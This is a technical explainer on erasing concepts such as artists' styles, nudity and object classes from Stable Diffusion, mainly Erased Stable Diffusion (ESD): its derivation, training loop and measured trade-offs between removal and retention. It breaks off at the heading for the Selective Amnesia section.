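# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by training on their outputs: ESD, Selective Amnesia and what they leave uncontrolled

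## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what it means to erase a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022, is the best-known open example. Concept erasure means changing such a model after its training so that it stops producing a target concept, such as an object, a painter's style, a real person, or a theme like nudity. Two methods from 2023 have become standard points of comparison. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), and *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) introduced the method of that name. Both reuse the ordinary training process of a diffusion model but change its objective.

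### Learning to predict noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which Stable Diffusion builds. It takes a clean training image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The time step $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 along the way, so $x_1$ looks almost like the original and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure static. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This estimate is the noise prediction, and training minimises its average squared error:

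$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Each training step draws an image, a time step and some noise, mixes the noise into the image in an amount set by the time step, and runs the network on the result. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in predicting the noise. The loss is a simplified form of a bound on how probable the model makes its training images. The exact bound weights the time steps unequally, but Ho and colleagues dropped this weighting because the model produced better images without it. Selective Amnesia relies on the link between the loss and probability. Heng and Soh define its objective in terms of image likelihood and, for a diffusion model, compute it from noise errors.

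To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the noising factor for one step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors up to $t$), $b_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise the sampler subtracts, $z$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. The noise prediction is the network's only output, so whatever the network has learned about cats or cubism can affect the picture only through that prediction.

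### How the prompt steers the picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. This design adds text to the process described so far and reduces the computation needed. An encoder compresses each image $x$ into a smaller array $z$, called a latent. Noising and denoising happen on latents, and a decoder turns the final latent into an image in a single pass. The noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again.

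The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors $\tau(y)$, roughly one per word, and each cross-attention layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's current representation of the noisy image, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the $W$ matrices are learned weights. Each position in the image supplies a query. The match between that query and each word's key sets a weight, and the position receives the weighted average of the words' values. Training is the same as before, except that the network now also sees the encoded prompt, written $c$ from here on, so its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$.

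The prompt's words enter the network through cross-attention, but the other layers also carry visual content. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of cars from different prompts and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. The cross-attention contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features either way.

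Most samplers also exaggerate the prompt's effect, using a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe. During training they replace the prompt with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. The sampler then runs the network twice per step and combines the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

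With $\alpha = 1$ this is just the prediction with the prompt. A larger $\alpha$ overshoots it: if one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then $\alpha = 3$ gives 0.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so $\alpha = 1+w$.)

The difference in brackets approximates, up to scale, the direction in which the ratio $p(z|c)/p(z)$ falls. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to $p(c|z)$, the probability that an image fits the prompt. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so a larger multiple of the difference pushes the image towards a better fit with the prompt. This interpretation is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any actual classifier. Stronger guidance produces cleaner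 individual images but less variety among them. ESD subtracts the same difference, a technique called negative guidance, to build a training target that points away from the concept.

### Why developers want concepts gone

Stable Diffusion was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions scraped from the web, and its developers left in the images that LAION had annotated as potentially inappropriate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave the model the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity; for Japan the figure was over 75%. They also assembled I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users, and two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the resulting images as inappropriate. One of these classifiers flags some harmless pictures, so the true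 rate is probably lower. Only 1.5% of the prompts were themselves toxic, so blocking bad words would probably miss most of the prompts that produce inappropriate images.

Newer models still have this problem. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on the same set of prompts, most of them adversarial. The share of images that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose by about six percentage points per year of release.

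Gandikota and colleagues note that prompts for "art in the style of" a named working illustrator can produce imitations good enough to threaten the value of the original work. Several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion over copyright. Heng and Soh also cite the risk of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images of real people, and in particular fake nudes of celebrities.

### Removal, retention and how researchers score them

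Erasing a concept requires both removal and retention. Removal means that prompts for the target no longer produce it. Retention means that the edited model still produces everything else as well as before, including neighbouring concepts, which resemble the target in appearance, meaning or the things they usually appear with. Unintended loss or distortion of other concepts is called spillover. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a model that produces only grey squares meets the first and an unedited model meets the second. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, a benchmark for erasure methods, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) counted seven earlier methods that had been used to erase an artistic style, none with a quantitative measurement of retention for that case.

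Three kinds of score recur in the literature:

- **FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, using features from an image classifier called Inception. Lower is better, though damage to a single concept can disappear in an average over thousands of pictures.
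- **CLIP score** measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP is a network that maps both to vectors, and Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score as 2.5 times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero.
- **Classifier accuracy** is the share of generated images that a trained classifier assigns to the concept in the prompt. After an erasure it should be low for the target and high for everything else.

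### What filters, guidance and retraining cost

Developers had other tools before erasure, but each has a drawback. The simplest is a filter that checks the finished image and withholds it if it fails. The first release of Stable Diffusion included one, but anyone can switch it off because the code and weights are public. Schramowski and colleagues found that the image site lexica.art generated pictures that the filter withholds.

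A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce its safeguards, but these also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading image generators on 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded risky. Of the prompts about individual privacy, the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 88% and Imagen 3 refused 36%. These rates overstate everyday refusals, because Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that tend to trigger them. Still, across models and categories, greater safety on harmful prompts was strongly associated with more refusals of harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898).

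Guidance at sampling time steers the image away from unwanted content without refusing outright. Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski et al.) does this by adding a third noise prediction at each step, conditioned on a text that lists the unwanted content, which takes 50% more network computation than ordinary guidance. At its strongest setting, the method cut the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 39% to 9%, while FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76. Human raters judged the quality of the guided image as good as or better than the original's in about 64% of comparisons. The larger weakness, shared with the filter, is that guidance is part of the sampling code, so a user who has the weights can leave it out.

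Retraining on filtered data changes the model itself but takes much more compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data without explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through both versions, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that users had to work harder to generate people, and it loosened the filter for the next version. Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating named artists, but the filter did not cause this. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed it to changes in how the model encodes and receives data.

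Stable Diffusion 2.0 is poor evidence about the effect of filtering alone, because so much else changed at once. Friedrich and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then generated 10,000 images from each trained model, 90% of them from adversarial prompts. When a full-sized collection contained 9.6% unsafe images, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. When it contained none, 16.6% were unsafe, and discarding every training image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged lowered this only to 13.6%.

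Filtering had no measurable effect on FID or CLIP score. This result fits poorly with the common claim, repeated in *M-ErasureBench* (2025), that retraining on curated data often harms image quality. An overly strict filter is a more likely cause of version 2.0's trouble with people than filtering in general. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the unsafe images that remain after filtering at least partly to the model's ability to compose images, which suggests that a generator can assemble some unsafe pictures from harmless parts.

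Even if filtering the training data worked perfectly, each newly unwanted concept would require another full training run, as Heng and Soh point out. Erasure is meant to make a lasting change to the weights with a small fraction of that training. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, train ESD for 1,000 steps with one example per step.

### What "behaviour-only" means

A behaviour-only method sets a training target for the model's predictions or images but none for its internal representations. The term describes only what the loss specifies. ESD and Selective Amnesia still change the inside of the model, because both update weights throughout the layers they train.

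ESD trains the edited model to output a particular noise prediction when a prompt names the concept, and it computes that target using a frozen copy of the original model. Selective Amnesia uses images as targets. The user chooses substitute images for the erased prompt, and the original model generates images for the prompts to remember. Heng and Soh also penalize changes to the weights, more heavily for weights that strongly affect how well the model fits sample images. This penalty applies directly to the network's internals, but it only discourages each weight from moving far and doesn't specify what the layers should compute when a prompt names the concept.

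We can split the network into a first part $h$, which turns the noisy image and prompt into an internal representation, and a second part $g$, which turns that representation into a noise prediction. The ESD loss depends only on the combined result $g(h(z_t,c,t))$. Suppose that in one edited model $h$ still separates Van Gogh from every other painter and $g$ ignores the distinction, while in another $h$ has lost the distinction altogether. If the two models give the same predictions on the training inputs, they have the same loss. Selective Amnesia's penalty might favour one of them, but only because its weights had moved less in the heavily penalised directions. Both methods also train on chosen prompts, so their effect on other prompts depends on how the change generalises.

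Other methods set internal targets. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, uses a direct formula to rewrite the cross-attention matrices that pass information about a word to the image network. Feature-level methods such as *SAEmnesia* (2025) use sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that separate a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

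### An evidence base from 2022

Most published results on erasure come from Stable Diffusion 1.x, a model family from 2022. Gandikota and colleagues and Heng and Soh worked mainly with version 1.4, and Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark on version 1.5. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that version 1.4 is still the model used most in erasure studies, though the paper also tests the newer FLUX. Using one old model makes methods easier to compare, but it ties many findings to one architecture. *GrOCE* (2025) reports results on four versions of Stable Diffusion, including 3.0, which has a transformer instead of the U-Net used in the 1.x models. A finding about which U-Net layers to retrain therefore needs to be tested again on version 3.0.

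## ESD: training the model to steer away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion needs only a short text naming the unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". It needs no collected pictures because the original model supplies both the training images and the training target. Gandikota and colleagues specify which images should become less probable and derive a formula for the noise prediction from that. They then train a copy of the model to produce that prediction on its own.

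### From a probability to a training target

The original model, with weights $\theta^*$, defines a probability $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ for every image $x$. It also implies a probability $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ that the image fits the description $c$. ESD aims for a new distribution that divides the first by a power of the second:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If two images were equally probable before erasure, and the concept has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.01 in the second, the second becomes 90 times as probable as the first with $\eta = 1$ and 8,100 times as probable with $\eta = 2$.

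Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. By Bayes' rule, $P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$, and $P(c)$ is the same for every image, so it vanishes when we take the gradient with respect to $x$:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x|c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction approximates this kind of gradient multiplied by a negative constant, $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. At any one time step the constant is the same in every term and cancels, which leaves a formula made only of noise predictions. Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the original model's prediction for the noisy image $x_t$ with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_c$ its prediction for the same image with the concept as the prompt. Then the target is

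$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\left[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing\right]$$

The bracket holds the difference that classifier-free guidance adds to strengthen a prompt. Here it has a minus sign, which makes it negative guidance. (The step from clean images to noisy ones is an approximation. Adding noise to the divided distribution doesn't give quite the same result as dividing the noisy distributions.)

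To show what the bracket contains, Gandikota and colleagues took its value at step 10 of a 50-step sampling run, multiplied it by ten and passed it through the image decoder. For "Van Gogh", "Pablo Picasso", "church" and "garbage truck", the decoded images showed patterns typical of the style or object.

There is a small mismatch between the derivation and the method. The derivation concerns $P_\theta(x)$, the images the model makes without any prompt, but ESD applies the target to the prediction with the prompt $c$:

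$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|^2\,\right]$$

So if training succeeds perfectly, the prompt "Van Gogh" produces images from the divided distribution. The loss doesn't require the model to avoid Van Gogh when it is given a different prompt or none at all.

### What should replace the concept?

Liu, Li and colleagues used a similar subtraction earlier in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022), where they combined noise predictions during sampling to express AND and NOT. They warned that NOT can be ill-defined, since the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, so they always paired the negated concept with a positive one. ESD's target has no positive concept, only the prediction for an empty prompt. When someone uses the trained model, the rest of their prompt partly serves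 as the positive concept. For example, a prompt for a peaceful park in Thomas Kinkade's style still specifies a park.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* that when "red" is removed from a red apple, a green apple is a sensible replacement, but "red" without context has no obvious replacement, and neither does nudity or an artist's style. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) notes that when the concept can be any phrase, its absence is not one coherent class of images.

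*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) raises a mathematical objection to negative guidance at sampling time. It applies equally to ESD's target, which uses the same formula with the same constant scale. Two images with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 of showing the concept almost certainly don't show it, so there is no reason to prefer either. But dividing by these probabilities makes the second image 100 times as probable relative to the first. A distribution over "everything except $c$" would instead multiply by $1 - P(c|x)$, which is 0.99 for the first image and 0.9999 for the second. Worse, where the concept's probability is zero, the quotient is infinite and may not define a distribution at all.

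Koulischer and colleagues derive the guidance strength needed for "everything except $c$". It is proportional to $P(c|x)/(1-P(c|x))$, so it approaches zero in images without the concept and grows as the concept's presence becomes more certain. They compared this varying scale with a constant one on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where they could compute every probability exactly. The varying scale reproduced the intended distribution, while the constant scale failed completely. They caution that the failure need not be as severe in spaces with many dimensions, and ESD's results on real images suggest that it is often less severe.

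Setting $\eta = 0$ avoids the problem. The target is then the original model's prediction for an empty prompt, so the model learns to treat "Van Gogh" like an empty prompt. Kim and colleagues use a similar target in their own method, but take it from the model being trained. According to a comment beside the loss in *train-esd-class.py*, an adapted copy of the ESD training script, matching the empty-prompt prediction "works the best". No experiment accompanies the comment, and the published ESD results all use $\eta$ of 1 or more.

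### The training loop

ESD keeps two copies of Stable Diffusion's image network. One stays frozen and the other, which starts out identical, receives all the updates. Each update goes as follows, with the sampling details from *train-esd-class.py*:

1. Pick a random stopping point in a 50-step sampling run.
2. Start from pure noise and let the copy in training denoise it as far as that point, with the concept as the prompt and a guidance scale of 3. The result is a partly denoised sample $x_t$.
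3. Run the frozen copy on $x_t$ twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
4. Combine the two predictions into the target.
5. Run the copy in training on $x_t$ with the concept as the prompt, and measure the squared error between its prediction and the target.
6. Adjust the chosen weights to reduce the error.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times with one sample per update, using the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Most of the computation goes into the second step. Sampling stops about halfway on average, and guidance requires two network evaluations per denoising step, so each sample takes about 50 evaluations. The remaining steps together need three.

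The copy being trained generates the samples, so they change as the erasure takes hold. Early samples for "Van Gogh" look like Van Gogh, and later ones look less and less like him. This is useful because the updates address whatever the edited model currently produces for the prompt. But the subtraction continues after the style has gone. The frozen copy still associates the prompt with his style, and its two predictions can differ a great deal even on an image unrelated to him. The target then pushes the model further away for no benefit, the weakness Koulischer and colleagues identify.

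### An example with single numbers

A noise prediction for Stable Diffusion is an array of 16,384 numbers, but one entry is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.8 for "Van Gogh". The concept's contribution is the difference, 0.6. With $\eta = 1$ the target is

$$0.2 - 1 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$$

The target is as far below 0.2 as the original prediction was above it. If the edited model currently predicts 0.8, the squared error for this entry is $(0.8 + 0.4)^2 = 1.44$, and training lowers the prediction towards $-0.4$.

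The effect grows once someone uses the edited model, because samplers usually apply guidance. At a scale of 7.5, which Gandikota and colleagues used for their nudity and image-quality tests, the original model gives

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 4.7$$

If training has hit its target exactly and the empty-prompt prediction is still 0.2, the edited model gives

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.4 - 0.2) = -4.3$$

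Ordinary guidance now pushes the image away from the prompt with the same force. In general, the guided prediction of a perfectly trained ESD model equals the empty-prompt prediction minus $\alpha\eta$ times the concept's contribution, where $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the multiplier is 22.5 for $\eta = 3$ and 75 for $\eta = 10$. Actual training may stop well short of these values, but the multiplication helps explain why a large $\eta$ could produce badly distorted images.

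### The loss covers only one prompt

Every term in the ESD loss involves the prediction for the target concept. No term compares the edited and original models on "Monet", "a dog" or an empty prompt. How well the model retains other concepts therefore depends on the short training run, the low learning rate and the choice of layers, none of which are part of the loss.

The empty prompt is the most important omission, since its prediction enters guided sampling for every other prompt. If the original model predicts 0.5 for some prompt and 0.2 for the empty prompt, guidance at 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If erasure shifts the empty-prompt prediction to 0.1 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, the guided result becomes $0.1 + 7.5 \times 0.4 = 3.1$. The shift of 0.1 therefore changes the guided result by 0.65, even though the prompt was not used in training.

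Hong, Lee and Woo (2023), in *All but One*, argue that this kind of drift is a problem. In their comparison images, ESD changed the layout and content of pictures that didn't involve the erased concept, and it tended to replace the concept itself with something completely unrelated. Their method adds a penalty for changing the model's empty-prompt prediction. They also object to the number of updates ESD makes, because each one can change the model in unwanted ways.

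The effect on other prompts is sometimes useful. Gandikota and colleagues tried erasing the Eiffel Tower without naming it, using five descriptions such as "A famous landmark of Paris" and training only the cross-attention layers. When prompts named the tower, it appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models. They concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase instead of overfitting to its words. That helps when a user asks for the same thing in different words, but it also means an erasure can affect other concepts with similar meanings.

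### ESD-x and ESD-u

Gandikota and colleagues propose two versions of ESD that use the same loss but train different weights. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words enter the image network. ESD-u trains the rest, although in *train-esd-class.py* it also leaves out the final output layer and the layers that process the time step.

ESD-x is well suited to erasing a living illustrator's style, because people usually get the style by typing the illustrator's name, and other artists may want theirs to stay in the model. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images prompted with his name, and their sample images in other painters' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed elements of his style from many of the other painters' images. This makes sense because ESD-u trains self-attention and the other non-text layers, which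 process every image whatever the prompt says. ESD-x trains cross-attention, which is more selective, but all words share its weights, so ESD-x doesn't guarantee that other names will be unaffected.

ESD-u is the better choice for nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that never mention it. Gandikota and colleagues compared the two versions on I2P prompts, using $\eta = 3$ for both. In the sexual category, a pair of classifiers flagged 35% of images from the original model, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

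### How well ESD removed artists' styles

For their main test of ESD-x, Gandikota and colleagues chose four modern artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Users had reportedly imitated all five with Stable Diffusion. Thirteen participants gave an average of 170 ratings each. For each rating, a participant saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. That image could be a real work by the artist, a work by a similar artist, or an image generated from a prompt with the artist's name.

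The study compared ESD-x with Safe Latent Diffusion, using the artist's name as the unwanted concept, and with an ordinary negative prompt containing the same name. Both alternatives steer the sampler without changing the model's weights. The "other artist" column below gives ratings for artists other than the one whose style was removed.

| Source of the image | Erased artist | Other artist |
|---|---|---|
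| Real work by the artist | 3.85 | – |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 | – |
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.21 | – |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

ESD-x did best on both removal and retention. Its rating of 1.12 is close to the lowest possible score, and it beat the alternatives by far more than the 95% confidence intervals, which are at most 0.16 either way for these three ratings. It interfered with other styles less than the other methods did, but the interference was probably not zero. Ratings for images of untouched artists fell from 3.21 to 2.92, and the intervals around those two ratings only just overlap. The ratings in the second column therefore don't fully support the claim Gandikota and colleagues based on them, that the method does not interfere with other styles.

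ESD's score of 1.12 is also hard to interpret on its own. Real paintings by a similar artist scored 3.16, so ESD's images looked much less like the target artist's work than those paintings did. ESD may have removed the style very thoroughly, or the prompt may now produce something odd. Participants rated only resemblance, so a blurry photograph would also have scored 1.

A second measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and higher values mean larger differences. Gandikota and colleagues used it to compare images from the edited and original models for ten erased styles, the first five plus Warhol, Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt and Caravaggio. The difference averaged about 0.38 for the erased style and 0.21 for unrelated styles. The erased style changed more in every case, but unrelated styles still changed more than half as much on average. LPIPS doesn't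 separate damage from harmless change, so some of the difference in unrelated styles may be a harmless rearrangement of the picture.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* also tests removing a single painting while keeping the painter's style. For this, training used noisy versions of the actual artwork instead of generated samples. Erasing Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* this way had little effect on his style or on other paintings the model had memorised. Erasing several artworks at once began to change other memorised artworks too, but left pictures that weren't artworks largely the same.

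### Nudity and ordinary pictures

Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on the single word "nudity" with $\eta = 1$, then generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, found exposed body parts in 134 images, 83% fewer than the 796 from the original model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had 417.

NudeNet has a high rate of false alarms for male genitalia. When Gandikota and colleagues checked this category by hand, they found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had removed it completely, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 had reduced it by 60%.

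How ESD compares with Safe Latent Diffusion depends on the detector. By NudeNet's count, ESD-u removed more nudity. But Gandikota and colleagues also ran a broader test combining NudeNet with Q16, a cautious classifier that flags many kinds of inappropriate image. In the sexual category, the combined test flagged 16% of ESD-u's images, compared with 14% of Safe Latent Diffusion's at its medium setting and 6% at its maximum. With $\eta = 10$, ESD-u's rate was still 8%. The paper's abstract describes the two methods as performing on par, which is fair given these mixed results.

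In the broader test, erasing "nudity" also cut the flagged share of images in the hate category from 40% to 25%, and in harassment from 34% to 16%. Violence fell only from 43% to 37%. Gandikota and colleagues present this as a benefit, and for a safety application it may well be one. Part of the drop may come from removing nudity from the images those prompts produced, since the test counted an image if either classifier flagged it. The edit could also have affected concepts other than nudity.

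"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also tests how well the edited models still make ordinary pictures, using images generated from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It scores these images with FID, where lower is better, and CLIP, where higher is better.

| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 14.50 | 0.1592 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | 13.68 | 0.1585 |
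| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | 17.27 | 0.1586 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 16.90 | 0.1594 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 18.76 | 0.1583 |

FID improved slightly at $\eta = 1$. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity matches it better. The figures for Safe Latent Diffusion come from that method's own paper. Gandikota and colleagues measured worse figures when they ran it themselves (18.71 and 25.29). The CLIP scores are not very informative, because they barely differ between models and the real photographs score lower (0.1561) than any of the generated images.

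### Ten object classes

The object experiment is the most informative about retention because it checks individual concepts. Gandikota and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and trained ten ESD-u models with $\eta = 1$, each erasing one class. They generated 500 images per class from the original model and each edited one, using the prompt "an image of a [class name]". A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, then chose the best label for each image. The table gives the percentage of erased-class images labelled correctly and the average accuracy lost on the other nine classes, in percentage points, starting with the erasures that damaged those classes most.

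| Erased class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 25.9 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| English springer | 92.5 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Tench | 78.4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Chain saw | 66.0 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
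| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 7.1 |
| **Average** | **78.2** | **12.6** | **15.0** |

Removal mostly worked. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 26 points, and erasing the garbage truck lowered it by nearly as much.

ESD failed most clearly on churches, with more than half of the pictures still passing as churches. In the failure cases that Gandikota and colleagues illustrate, churches lost their crosses and parachutes lost their ribbed texture, but both objects were still there. ESD seems to have removed each object's most distinctive attribute and left the rest. The loss allows this because it sets a target for the noise prediction and has no term for whether the finished picture still shows a church.

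Removing a class more completely didn't always do more damage to the others. Erasing church left the highest remaining accuracy and did the least harm to other classes (7 points), and erasing French horn left the lowest and did the most. But erasing golf ball cut its accuracy from 97.4% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy on the other classes by only 10.5 points. The cassette player is a poor test of removal because the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette player images.

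Given these figures, the claim that ESD interferes little with other concepts is reasonable for ESD-x and artists' styles but much too generous for ESD-u and objects. Gandikota and colleagues state on their project page that the method erases a concept "while minimizing" interference with others, and in the paper they describe accuracy on the other classes as remaining high. But a golf ball and a French horn have almost nothing in common, so the losses in the table are damage to concepts far from the target. The experiment didn't include close neighbours, such as a trumpet for the French horn. Gandikota and colleagues do list the trade-off between complete erasure and interference among the method's limitations.

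### Choosing the strength

The same trade-off appears when $\eta$ varies and the concept stays fixed. Gandikota and colleagues trained three ESD-u models to erase nudity, generated 1,000 images of each Imagenette class with each model, and ran the classifier again.

| $\eta$ | Fall in nudity | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

These percentages mean that about 135, 96 and 64 of the original 796 flagged images remain at $\eta = 1$, 3 and 10. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 removes roughly 40 more flagged images and doubles the harm to objects. Raising it from 3 to 10 removes about 30 more and again more than doubles the harm. Most of the benefit comes at $\eta = 1$, the paper's default. Gandikota and colleagues point out that whether removing the last few dozen images justifies the added harm depends on the application.

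With $\eta = 1$, the model trained to erase nudity had a better FID on COCO than the original model, but its accuracy on objects fell by 7%. Because FID is an aggregate measure, it would not have revealed this loss on its own.

The best value of $\eta$ differs between models. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapted ESD's target to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. On the Emu3-Gen model, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 2 cut nudity on a set of adversarial prompts from 11.6% to 5.3%, but FID worsened from 15.3 to 25.6. On Janus-Pro, $\eta = 10$ worked well and left FID about the same as before erasure.

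### ESD in newer models and as a baseline

ESD's target can be adapted to newer models than the one it was designed for. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) judged the published version of ESD incompatible with this and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead. However, the same subtraction works on velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method called EraseAnything that uses ESD's loss in that form for Flux, a newer image model. *FADE* (2026) applies the target to video generation, using a model that has already undergone one round of erasure as the frozen copy.

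The autoregressive version was harder to develop. In ESD, the frozen model makes both predictions from the same noisy image, so they differ only because of the prompt, which helps keep training stable. Shakibania and colleagues found that an earlier autoregressive adaptation compared predictions from two separately generated images, making the training targets so erratic that image quality collapsed before the concept was erased. Using the same partial image for both predictions fixed this.

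Researchers also still run the original as a baseline, but not always with the original settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains ESD-x for 200 updates per erasure at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a fifth of the original number of updates at ten times the original rate. The loss has no retention term, and the training schedule is one of the few things that limit spillover, so two papers' "ESD" scores can come from models with quite different amounts of damage.

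## Selective Amnesia: replacing a concept while protecting the rest

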